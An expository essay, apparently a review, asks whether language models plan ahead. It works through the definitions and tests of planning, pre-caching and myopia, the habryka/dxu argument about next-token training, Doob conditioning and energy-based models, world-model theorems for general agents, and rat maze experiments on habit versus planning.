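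The model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 does not meet this criterion for planning because it need not represent any later number. If someone changes an activation so that the model prints 7 instead of 6, every later number may change too, but only because the model reads its own output. An experimenter testing for forward planning therefore has to check that the intervention did not affect later tokens only through the text the model had already printed.

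In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active when the model has read "Texas". Removing it at that point may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would satisfy the condition for forward planning. But the representation probably doesn't help produce "is", since the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. In that case there is no backward planning, so the model is not planning under this definition.

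Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". Here the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun. The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit that spans more than one token, so they use a second task. The model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" because the next word will be "1". The model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a unit.

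A speaker may have "Austin" ready before she says "is" without this affecting her choice of "is". If planning means choosing present steps based on later states, then "is" was not a planned step, and the backward condition correctly excludes it. The condition may still seem too demanding, since she had in some sense planned her sentence.

Terminology varies between papers. Maar and colleagues say a model plans forward if it forms an early representation that encodes properties of a later token, even if the representation has no effect. For successful planning, they also require the representation to have a causal effect and the intermediate tokens to make the later token more likely. A claim that a model "plans forward" may therefore mean in one paper that such a representation exists, and in another that the model uses it.

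### Testing for a planned word

Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with two tests. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many components, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The first test, future-token encoding, checks whether a component promotes a later token. Every component has a direction in the space of activations, and the network's output matrix converts that direction into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A component passes for a later token yₘ if yₘ is among the highest-scoring tokens.

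The second test is precursor influence. The experimenter subtracts a multiple of the component's direction at some early position and lets the model continue writing. If yₙ is the token whose prediction is being studied and yₘ is a later token, the component has precursor influence on yₘ when yₙ changes, at least one token between them changes, and yₘ disappears from the output. The model is planning at that early position if the same component passes both tests.

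In the carrot couplet that Maar and colleagues recount, suppressing "rabbit" in the Claude model changed "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". If yₙ is "like" and yₘ is "rabbit", all three changes occur. If yₙ is "His", the example fails the test, because both lines begin with "His hunger was". A finding of planning therefore applies to the choice of a particular word, not to the whole line.

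Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a component promotes the later token but affects it only immediately before the model writes it. They label a component "neither" if it promotes no later token. A fourth label, "can't say", covers cases such as a later token that already appears in the prompt, where the model may just be attending to that earlier occurrence. Testing every component in every layer at every position would take far too long, so the procedure first isolates the components that account for most of the prediction of yₙ. It then discards those that promote no later token and suppresses the rest in groups.

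The two definitions give the same result for the couplet but not for simpler cases. In the table, we assume that a model has an early representation of the later word and that this representation works as described above.

| Later word | Earlier word | Forward planning | Backward planning | Precursor influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | like | yes | yes | yes |
| Austin | is | yes | no | no, because "is" stays the same |
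| accountant | an | yes | yes | no, because no word comes between |

Read literally, precursor influence excludes the accountant case, one of the clearest examples under the other definition. None of the four labels fits "Austin" well either. The model settled on the word early, so it did not improvise in the ordinary sense, but the procedure would probably classify the representation as improvisation because the representation affects "Austin" and no earlier word.

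A more serious weakness is that precursor influence requires the intermediate words to change, but doesn't require the original ones to have prepared for anything. If a disturbance makes the model start a different sentence, the later word will usually disappear whether or not the old sentence was leading up to it. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases where the output becomes nonsense, but a fluent new sentence can still pass the test. To check for this problem, Maar and colleagues remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to complete what remains. If it supplies a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, the remaining words do lead up to the rhyme.

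The opposite error, missing planning that occurred, is also possible. A model that represents "teacher" should write "a" before it, but it would probably have written "a" anyway because that is the more common article. Suppressing "teacher" then leaves the article unchanged, even if the representation had contributed to the choice. Measuring the shift in the probability of "a" is more sensitive than checking whether the article changes.

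### Work done early for later tokens

A network can also prepare for a later token without affecting the words in between. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might be useful at a later one. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it is likely to be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the present token. Under their breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes what is most useful for the present token, and this also helps with later tokens.

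Pre-caching is possible because of how training assigns credit. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Imagine that the network had a separate copy of its weights, θᵢ, for each position i, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The total adjustment is then based on the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i reflect how the computation at position i affects the prediction made there, while those with j > i reflect how it affects later predictions, through activations that later positions read. Wu and colleagues call the terms with j > i off-diagonal, and these terms reward pre-caching. Training without them, which the paper calls myopic training, produces a network that does no computation solely to help later predictions. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best ordinary one.

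They first built a task that ought to require pre-caching. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ. Usually it only has to return that number, but with probability p it has to return

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network. It is easier to calculate one at each position and add them up when the sum is needed. With p at 0.1, a network with ordinary training had a normalised loss of 0.016, compared with 0.97 for a myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even with p at 0.01, when there is about a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will never be used.

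The results for natural language were much less striking. On the small GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters), the loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of having earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what happened in models of this size, and that pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They started the larger models from ordinarily trained checkpoints, so some of the increase in loss under myopic training may come from disrupting what those models had learned.

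A model can do pre-caching or backward planning without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve the future. Retrieving "Austin" while the next word is obviously "is" would be pre-caching, and it doesn't change the prediction of "is". Working out "accountant" in order to choose "an" would be backward planning. This improves the prediction of the present word, so it leaves a breadcrumb, and a myopic network could learn to do it. The myopia gap therefore measures how much a network gains from pre-caching, and a small gap is not evidence that the network chooses words without regard to later ones.

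### The one-token reasoner

This bears on a common argument that training on next-token prediction cannot produce planning. Two contributors to the forum LessWrong, habryka and dxu, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, worked through a careful version of it when GPT-4 was one of the leading models. The case that habryka made has four premises:

1. Search is a repetitive process, and a single forward pass does not seem to allow the right kind of repetition.
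2. Almost all of the training rewards prediction of the next token. Feedback on whole completions accounts for a tiny share of the data.
3. In training, the model predicts each token from the true text before it and never from tokens it has produced itself. Its outputs therefore have no effect on its later predictions, and it gets no feedback on such effects.
4. Training therefore gives it no reason to output a token that is a poor prediction now but would make later tokens easier.

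On this view, any goal-directed computation the model does is aimed at the next token, which makes it a "1-token reasoner". A 2-token reasoner would be trained on both tokens of a completion jointly, with the second conditioned on the first token it actually produced. In a 100-token reasoner, training would have shaped the first 99 tokens partly to set up the last.

The main counterexample from dxu was AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games. Its network outputs probabilities for the next move in one forward pass. It learned these by imitating the results of a search through 800 positions, so dxu expected its internal computation to include something like looking past the next move, even though the objective doesn't include later moves. The text that language models imitate also comes from people who think ahead. dxu argued that a sufficiently large model trained on the writings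 of a superintelligence could not imitate them without some search-like reasoning inside a forward pass.

In reply, habryka said that the model would still have to fit the imitation into a single pass, and agreed that a model able to imitate a superintelligence would have to search in this way. They still disagreed about whether reasoning learned in this way could be chained together. Letting AlphaZero search more than 800 positions improves its play, and dxu took this as a sign that abilities learned over short stretches usually extend to longer ones. If language models had learned to reason over 2,048 tokens, habryka would have accepted the comparison, but he thought they had learned to reason over only one token.

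The premises support a narrower conclusion than the one habryka drew. Suppose a poet chose "like a starving" because they planned to write "rabbit" next. A model predicts the poet's words better if it also anticipates "rabbit", so next-token training rewards backward planning wherever the human author planned. It does not reward planning around the model's own limitations. In habryka's example, a model can see only a limited stretch of text and would benefit from restating the problem before it passes out of view. People rarely need to do this, so it rarely appears in their writing, and a model that imitates them will not learn it.

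Independent work supports the worry about the third premise. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that teacher forcing, which trains a model on true prefixes, can fail to produce even an accurate next-token predictor on certain kinds of task. They recommend training models to predict several tokens at once, and habryka predicted that joint training of this sort would lead to quite different cognition. In the small models studied in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, multi-token training only modestly reduced short-sighted behaviour. This is a weak test of habryka's prediction, because multi-token training usually still compares the model's guesses with a fixed text, whereas habryka wanted each token to depend on the model's own earlier ones.

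Another objection is to any attempt to infer how a system thinks from what it was trained to do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, this inference confuses levels, because at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sense datum. The objection weakens the inference from a model's training objective to the conclusion that it does not plan, but it is not evidence that the model plans.

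### Time that grows with the horizon

During the dialogue, dxu proposed using running time to distinguish a heuristic from reasoning about outcomes. A heuristic performs a fixed check on the present state, so it takes the same time, O(1), however far away the goal is. Search takes longer the further ahead it has to look, because there are more states to consider.

dxu recognised that every forward pass takes constant time, so a test based on running time would count everything a network does in one pass as a heuristic. dxu answered that a large enough network has room within the pass for some search-like computation, in which it considers states beyond the next one. The test would then have to apply to the computation within the pass. One could check, for example, whether a network needs more of its layers to choose a move when the decisive position is further ahead, and whether it starts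 to fail when it has too few layers.

Even in this form, the test can produce both false negatives and false positives. A program that always looks exactly two moves ahead computes what its moves would lead to, yet its running time stays roughly constant. Adding up a longer column of figures takes a program more time but involves no look-ahead. Running time that grows with the horizon is good evidence of look-ahead only when the extra time is spent on states that the system has not yet reached.

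The limit applies to a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use more passes on a harder problem. The architecture allowed this at the time of the dialogue, as habryka acknowledged, but he doubted whether training gave models any incentive to use the extra passes well.

### Three ways of being short-sighted

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "myopic", which people apply to a model's thinking, its objective and its relation to the effects of its output. The LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates these three uses and argues that training on human text encourages only the third kind of myopia.

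A model is cognitively myopic if it does not consider the future at all. Next-token training doesn't encourage this, because the next move in a recorded chess game depends on what the player thought would follow.

An objective is myopic if only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Next-token training is not quite myopic, since the off-diagonal terms reward computation that helps later predictions. A model can therefore give up a little accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one. The post cites evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as they read its name, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". It also describes informal experiments in which blocking this kind of training signal hurt performance only slightly at 117 million parameters but more as models grew. These results agree with those of Wu and colleagues, but the post gives no figures.

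Finally, a model is consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its own outputs. Training on a fixed human text does push a model toward consequence-blindness, because the next passage is the same whatever the model predicts. Only this part of habryka's argument holds after accounting for gradients that flow back from later tokens, a point that commenters on the dialogue clarified.

A commenter on the post gives an example that separates the last two senses. A network has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Suppose the part that produces the second answer is too weak to compute it from 55 alone. The part that produces the first answer could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which encodes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Training will not produce this behavior, because the second part receives the true value, 55, instead of the first part's output,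 and the extra decimals only make the first answer less accurate. But if both parts share an earlier stage, training will shape that stage to serve both answers, so the network prepares for the later answer in its internal computation and not in its output.

Consequence-blindness is a property of the training, and a model may generalise in ways that the training did not reward. Consequence-blindness also weakens when the training text includes the output of earlier language models, because the text then depends partly on how such models behave.

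### Training on whole completions

The premise that feedback on completions hardly matters has held up worst. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) points out that next-token prediction describes only the first stage of training a language model. In later stages, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole completion, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring completions more likely. This training is not consequence-blind, because the model now conditions on its own earlier tokens and the score depends on the completion they lead to.

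In the dialogue, habryka described almost exactly this arrangement as the case his argument would not cover. A model would write a chain of thought, only its final output would count as the prediction, and reinforcement learning would act on the result. He thought a few hundred to a thousand examples might be enough to teach a model to restate a problem before losing track of it. He also suspected that mechanisms a model had developed for predicting single tokens would transfer easily to longer goals, though he could not spell out the argument.

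*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* analyses the simple task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The training data mix short answers with long ones that work through the problem. When the long answers are rare, next-token prediction alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. Adding reinforcement learning enables the model to generalise, and its responses become longer, which gives it more computation before it answers.

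A token's later effects can thus influence whether training reinforces it, contrary to habryka's fourth premise. But this can happen without the model representing those effects, as with the walker's habit of giving up coins. Common methods give every token in a completion the same credit, including tokens that contributed nothing to the result. A model might restate a problem because it represents the approaching loss of context, or because completions that contained a restatement happened to score well in training. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to find a representation of the approaching loss, suppress it and see whether the model still restates the problem.

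## Why output probabilities alone cannot settle the matter

habryka and dxu disagreed about whether a model that predicts one token at a time also reasons one token at a time. dxu thought that it need not.

Probability theory supports dxu here. A rule for choosing single steps and a preference over whole sequences can describe the same process, and neither shows how a system arrives at its steps.

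### From whole texts to single tokens

The product formula in the first section is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts. For example, it would hold for a language with only five texts, each two words long.

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| red fox | 0.20 |
| red hen | 0.20 |
| red cat | 0.20 |
| black dog | 0.36 |
| black cow | 0.04 |

To turn this list into a step rule, we first add up the probabilities of the texts that begin with each word, which gives 0.6 for "red" and 0.4 for "black". We then divide each text's probability by the total for its first word to get the probability of its second word. After "black", the probability of "dog" is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.9 gives back 0.36. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) starts from this two-way conversion. Each distribution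 over whole texts has exactly one matching step rule, and vice versa.

A program that draws the first word at random with these probabilities, and then the second, writes "black dog" 36 per cent of the time, just as it would if it drew whole texts at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as the alternative to sampling, always takes the most likely next token. Here it chooses "red" and then one of three animals, producing a text with probability 0.20, although "black dog" is nearly twice as likely. Greedy decoding therefore neither samples whole texts nor reliably finds the most likely one.

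A less drastic way to favour likely words is to lower a model's temperature. A temperature of one half squares every next-token probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises "red" from 60 to about 69 per cent. If we square the probabilities of the five whole texts instead, "black" becomes the likelier first word, at about 52 per cent, because one very likely text begins with it. By the chain rule, this second distribution can also be generated one word at a time, but the probabilities for the first word then have to reflect what can follow it.

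### A walk that has to end at +2

A walk starts at 0 and takes four steps, each up or down by 1 with equal probability. Of its 16 possible paths, the four with three steps up and one down end at +2. What does the walk look like at each step if we consider only these four?

Let h(s) be the chance that a free walk now in state s will end at +2, where the state includes both the position and the number of steps taken. By Bayes' rule, the probability of moving from s to s′, given that the walk ends at +2, is

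P(s′ | s, end) = P(s′ | s) · P(end | s′) / P(end | s) = P(s′ | s) · h(s′) / h(s)

This is Doob's h-transform. The new step probability is the old one times h(next) / h(now). We can find h by working backwards from the fourth step, after which h is 1 at +2 and 0 at every other position. At each earlier state, h is the average of its values at the two possible next states.

At the start, h is 4/16, or 1/4. After a step up, the walk needs two more ups and one down, which happens in 3 of 8 cases. After a step down, it needs three ups in a row, which happens in 1 of 8. So the probability that the first step goes up is

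1/2 · (3/8) / (1/4) = 3/4

The same calculation covers every state from which the walk can still end at +2.

| Steps taken | Position | h | Chance that the next step goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | +1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| 1 | −1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | +3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After a first step down, every later step of the walk goes up. If the walk climbs to +3, it always turns back. An observer would naturally say that the walk corrects its mistakes.

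Each entry in the last column is the number of ups still needed divided by the number of steps left. The same rule works for the walker on the grid in the section on outcomes, which makes 20 moves and ends at (10, 10). If it goes up with this probability at each move, it always arrives, and all 184,756 routes are equally likely. After five ups in a row, for example, its chance of going up again has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3.

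*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) applies Doob's formula to language models that must produce text in a formal grammar, such as valid computer code. Here h is the chance that the model, continuing the current text without constraints, would end with something grammatical. Hard masking, which takes less computation, only blocks tokens that make a grammatical ending impossible, and this distorts the distribution. In the walk, masking leaves the first step at 1/2 because +2 is still reachable after a step either way, so the path that goes down first occurs half the time instead of a quarter. The masked and conditioned walks both always end at +2, so their outcomes do not distinguish them, but their step probabilities differ because only the conditioned walk weights each step by the chance of reaching +2 from there.

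### Three programs with the same output

Three quite different programs could produce the conditioned walk. The first is a filter. It tosses a fair coin four times and prints the resulting walk only if it ends at +2. On average it makes four walks for each one it prints. No toss depends on where the walk needs to end, and the program never corrects a walk that goes the wrong way. It discards the walks that go down and fail to recover.

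The second program has a table of the seven probabilities in the last column above. It looks up its current state, draws a random number and moves. The table contains neither h nor any mention of +2. Whoever filled it in may have calculated h or just counted the steps in a few thousand walks from the filter.

The third program stores the target and the rule of the fair walk. Before each step, it goes through every way the walk could continue, calculates what fraction would end at +2 after a step up and after a step down, and adjusts its probabilities accordingly.

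No statistical test on the printed walks could distinguish these programs, however many walks it used. But only the third program counts as planning under the step criterion.

A walker could apply the filter itself by imagining random walks until one ended at +2 and then carrying that one out. It would be generating candidate plans and selecting one by its predicted outcome, which is search in the sense that Taufeeque and colleagues use. The calculation is the same as when an experimenter throws away the failed walks, but here the walker makes the selection, before it moves. The printed walk does not show who made the selection or when.

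The computation these methods require can help rule some of them out. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes computing the conditioned paths by filtering as highly inefficient and in many cases impossible. A filter that kept only grid walks ending in the far corner, (20, 0), would discard more than a million for each one it kept. Exact look-ahead can also be impractical. *LatticeBridge* (2026) gives the backward calculation of h for a language model that carries its memory in a continuous hidden state, and explains that it is intractable because there are too many possible states to work through. An observer who knows how much time and memory a system has can therefore exclude some mechanisms, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the output probabilities.

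Researchers have used training to convert a generator defined by scores on whole strings into one that works step by step. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) worked with random strings of 30 bits that had to contain a particular motif. One motif was 13 bits long, and fewer than one random string in 450 contains it. They fitted a score for whole strings to some examples, then trained a small recurrent network to produce strings one bit at a time with matching probabilities. With only 500 examples, these networks produced the motif more than 200 times as often, on average, as networks with ordinary next-bit training. With 20,000 examples, ordinary training did about as well. These results show that the requirement on the whole string came to affect the networks' single steps, but not whether a network represents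 the rest of the motif while it is producing the beginning.

Parshakova and colleagues also distinguish matching a distribution from maximising a score. A policy that only maximises a score tends to concentrate on a few sequences. In our example, it could print up, up, up, down every time and get the maximum score, but its output distribution would no longer match the filter's.

We can thus infer from the distribution of the conditioned walk that h is reflected in the steps, but not how it got there. Even this inference assumes that the free walk was fair. If the first step goes up three times out of four, it could come from a fair coin whose probability was multiplied by 1.5 to account for the future, or from a biased coin with no adjustment. We can observe only the product of the free probability and the adjustment. The same problem arises for the rhyming model in the section on outcomes,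 because nobody has a record of its "free" text.

### The older case in physics

Physicists have long described the same motion in two ways. Someone throws a ball straight up and catches it at the same height two seconds later. According to Newton's laws, gravity at each instant changes the ball's velocity at a rate of about 9.8 metres per second every second. The principle of least action compares whole paths instead. Of all the ways the height could vary between the throw and the catch, the ball follows the one with the least action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the two seconds. (In some other problems, the action is only stationary, meaning that small changes to the path make almost no difference to it.) The ball rises 4.9 metres under both descriptions, and physicists can derive either from the other.

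The ball's present velocity and the force on it are enough to determine what it does next, so it does not need to compare paths. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who proposed an early version of the principle of least action in the 1740s, nevertheless took the principle as evidence of purpose in nature.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) recounts a similar change in linguistics in the 1990s, when Optimality Theory replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating linguistic forms with direct descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. A linguist can prefer the newer descriptions without claiming that speakers compare complete candidate forms in their heads.

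The same work also builds look-ahead into a language model by supplying it with possible continuations. On several tasks, the model outperformed ordinary models with more parameters. On some of these, though, the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than the information in the continuations. So even when researchers know that a system has look-ahead machinery, better predictions do not establish that the machinery works as intended.

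### Language models and the soft Bellman equation

The walk either ends at +2 or it doesn't. Blondel and colleagues consider preferences that come in degrees. In an energy-based model, every complete text has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The score is a sum of contributions r(s, y), one for each token y added to a text s. If there is no natural way to divide it up, the whole score can go on the last token. The matching step rule is then

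q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

V(s) = log Σ_y exp q(s, y)

p(y | s) = exp( q(s, y) − V(s) )

Here s + y is the text after adding y, and q is the score that a next-token model uses to choose among tokens. V(s) summarises all the ways the text s could continue, with more weight on those that score well. The token that ends the text has no V term because nothing follows it. Together, the two lines are a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, called "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials behaves like a smoothed maximum.

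Doob's formula is the special case in which each step of the walk has a score of log ½, except that the last step has a score of minus infinity if the walk ends anywhere other than +2, which excludes that walk. V is then the logarithm of h. At the start, q is log(3/16) for a step up and log(1/16) for a step down, so V is log(4/16), and the probability of going up is again 3/4.

Blondel and colleagues prove that each r corresponds to exactly one q, and that the two models give every text the same probability. Next-token models can therefore express any preference over whole texts that an energy-based model can. They also prove that both kinds of model have the same lowest possible loss on a set of prompts and responses. Nagarajan and Bachmann traced some planning failures to training on true prefixes. Blondel and colleagues use the equal-loss result to reply that the training objective is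 sound and the difficulty lies in reaching its minimum. They checked the result on tiny artificial languages, where a computer can add up the scores of all possible texts. The two kinds of model reached the same loss, and their losses were close throughout training.

The equations also describe the goal of training a model with rewards for whole completions. A common objective balances the reward against staying close to the original model. The optimal distribution then multiplies each text's original probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results. Sampling directly from this distribution is usually intractable, so developers train a next-token model to approximate it. As the approximation improves, the model's individual steps increasingly reflect rewards given only for the finished text.

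These proofs concern what Blondel and colleagues call function space, where a function can be a table of any size. The computation needed to convert a next-token model into whole-text scores grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for the reverse conversion grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the first takes about a million operations and the second about 10⁹⁴. Training on examples avoids the explicit conversion, but a real network is not guaranteed to find the right q.

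For imperfect networks, they derive a bound:

KL divergence ≤ 2T · (largest error in q)

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and T is the maximum length of the text. With T at 500 tokens and no error above 0.001, the bound is 1, and it gets looser as texts get longer. A sufficiently large Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can make the error as small as one likes, but the result behind this claim requires the Transformer's width to grow with the vocabulary.

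They also acknowledge that q must both score the current token and estimate the value of everything that might follow. The network computing q has access only to the preceding text, while a network that scores complete texts can read them in both directions. Which of the two functions is harder to learn remains an open question.

Blondel and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that an autoregressive model is inherently able to look ahead, provided that it can learn q. If looking ahead means computing later states before taking a step, their theorem shows only that the correct q has the values that such a computation would produce. A trained network could store those values or approximate them by other means.

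The output probabilities also do not determine V. For the same conditioned walk, we could have set r to the logarithm of the final step probabilities, starting with log(3/4) for a first step up. V would then be zero everywhere. The two descriptions give identical walks, even though only the first includes a value for the future at every step. An observer who finds V in the equations learns how the score was divided, but would need other evidence to show that the system contains anything corresponding to V.

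### What wide competence reveals about an agent

The strongest case for learning more from behaviour alone concerns agents that can pursue many different goals on request. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is competent enough, an observer can recover a world model from its choices. A world model here is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

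The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state fully, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A simple goal is to be in some state or take some action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A more complex goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

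The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent, in that for every goal of depth up to n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best agent succeeds)

For n greater than 1, the theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

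For example, if P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.07. It shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle deeper goals.

To see how the extraction works, suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer asks the robot to press a red or blue button and then push the door ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so it does best to pick the likelier result. When r is 6, "at most 6" has a probability of 35 per cent, so a good robot presses blue. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 62 per cent, so it presses red. The observer sees the robot switch to red at 7 and infers that the door opens about seven times in ten.

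The estimate is rough, since a door that opened on 65 per cent of pushes would make the robot switch at the same point. More pushes make the estimate more precise, but they require the robot to handle deeper goals. An imperfect robot may also switch a little early or late, which adds to the uncertainty. The observer can repeat the procedure for each state, action and possible result, and so reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

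This is an advance on the good regulator theorem, an older result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. As Richens and colleagues point out, that theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator has a deterministic policy. The policy could be to take the same action in every state. People often cite the theorem for the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

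If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach at the next step, its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The agent must be competent at longer tasks to provide such limits, but the theorem's bound for every goal may be stricter than necessary in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

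### Having a model and planning with it

The theorem still does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure takes only the policy as input, so it gives the same result for any two systems with the same policy. If engineers replaced the robot's controller with a table of the best action for every history and goal, the observer would extract the same 70 per cent from the table.

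One reply is that no such table could exist. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). An agent that can handle them all must rely on something much smaller than a table, by the argument from limited memory in the section on outcomes, and a model of the environment is a natural candidate. This makes look-ahead more likely in a very general agent. But the extraction in the proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence on only about n goals, and the answers to so small a set might well fit in a table.

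An agent may also have an accurate world model but use it badly, choosing poor actions because of errors in planning. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure could then miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's activations might find.

Several works from 2026 have tested how far the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. Cifuentes extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, provided the random agents have a failure rate below one half. The button example shows why this limit is needed. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue, then pushes the door as required, succeeds half the time whatever the door is like. The best robot can at most succeed every time, so this one always does at least half as well as the best, even though we can learn nothing from its choice of button.

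*World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines agents that are not competent across the whole set of goals. For such an agent, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would count as competent, so the agent's behaviour does not identify the true environment. The paper proposes making claims only about particular transitions, especially bottlenecks that the agent must handle well to succeed at all.

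*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts models from an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action, rather than from its choices alone. In a simulated arm-reaching task, training on just four target positions was enough to recover an accurate model, and a new policy trained on that model did nearly as well as possible. Agents that performed better also tended to encode more accurate models. The new policy's success shows that the extracted information is good enough to plan with. But it was the researchers who extracted the model and trained a policy on it, and the original agent may never have used the information that way.

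*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own trajectory, with no separate input identifying their situation. Any information about the environment must then be in the agent's memory. This is closer to a claim about the system's internals, but a memory of how the environment works can support a learned habit as easily as look-ahead.

The original theorem is even harder to apply to a language model's writing. If the states are texts and the actions are tokens, as in the equations of Blondel and colleagues, every action predictably adds its token to the end of the text, so there is nothing to learn about the transitions. The text also never returns to an earlier state, which violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. The theorem is more informative about a language model that controls a robot or operates software,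 where actions have uncertain effects and a mistake can sometimes be undone. It gives no reason to think that a model completing a couplet represented "rabbit" before the line began.

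## Tests that change the goal, the route or the surface

Two systems that behave alike in a familiar setting may behave differently when the setting changes. Suppose someone oils the stiff door from the previous section, so that it opens almost every time. A robot that works from a table of the best answers for the old door will keep using them, while one that keeps and consults an estimate of how often the door opens can adjust after a few pushes.

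Psychologists have built experiments on this idea for about eighty years. After a subject learns a task, the experimenters change one thing about it and compare what the subject does next with what they would expect from planning and from habit.

### A rat and a left turn

A plus maze has four arms that meet in the middle. A rat starts at the end of the south arm and finds food at the end of the west arm, so it turns left. With practice it does this every time, but it could have learned either to go to the place where the food is or to turn left. To find out which, the experimenter starts it from the north arm. A rat heading for the place now has to turn right, while a rat with a habit of turning left ends up in the empty east arm.

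In 1946 Edward Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish compared how easily rats learned to go to a particular place and to make a particular turn. They started each rat sometimes from one end of the maze and sometimes from the other. One group always found food in the same place, and the other always found it after the same turn. The place group learned quickly, while some rats in the turn group had still not learned by the end of the experiment. Other laboratories sometimes got the opposite result, and the outcome depended heavily on how many landmarks the rats could see from the maze.

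Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed in 1996 that the same rat can switch from going to a place to repeating a turn. After a week of training, most of their rats went to the place where they had found food when they started from the opposite arm. After another week, most made the old turn instead. When the researchers used a local anaesthetic to silence the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, the well-trained rats went to the place again. They had not forgotten where the food was, but they had stopped using that knowledge to choose which way to turn.

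Going to the right place doesn't require planning either. A rat could approach whichever arm lies under the window, as the torpedo steers toward the sound of a ship. The test rules out only the habit of making a fixed turn.

### Food that has lost its appeal

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the goal without changing the route to it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual design. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one of the flavours unappealing to the animal, for example by pairing it with illness. The animal then has access to both levers again, but neither delivers any food, so it can't learn from new experience that one of them now leads to something unpleasant.

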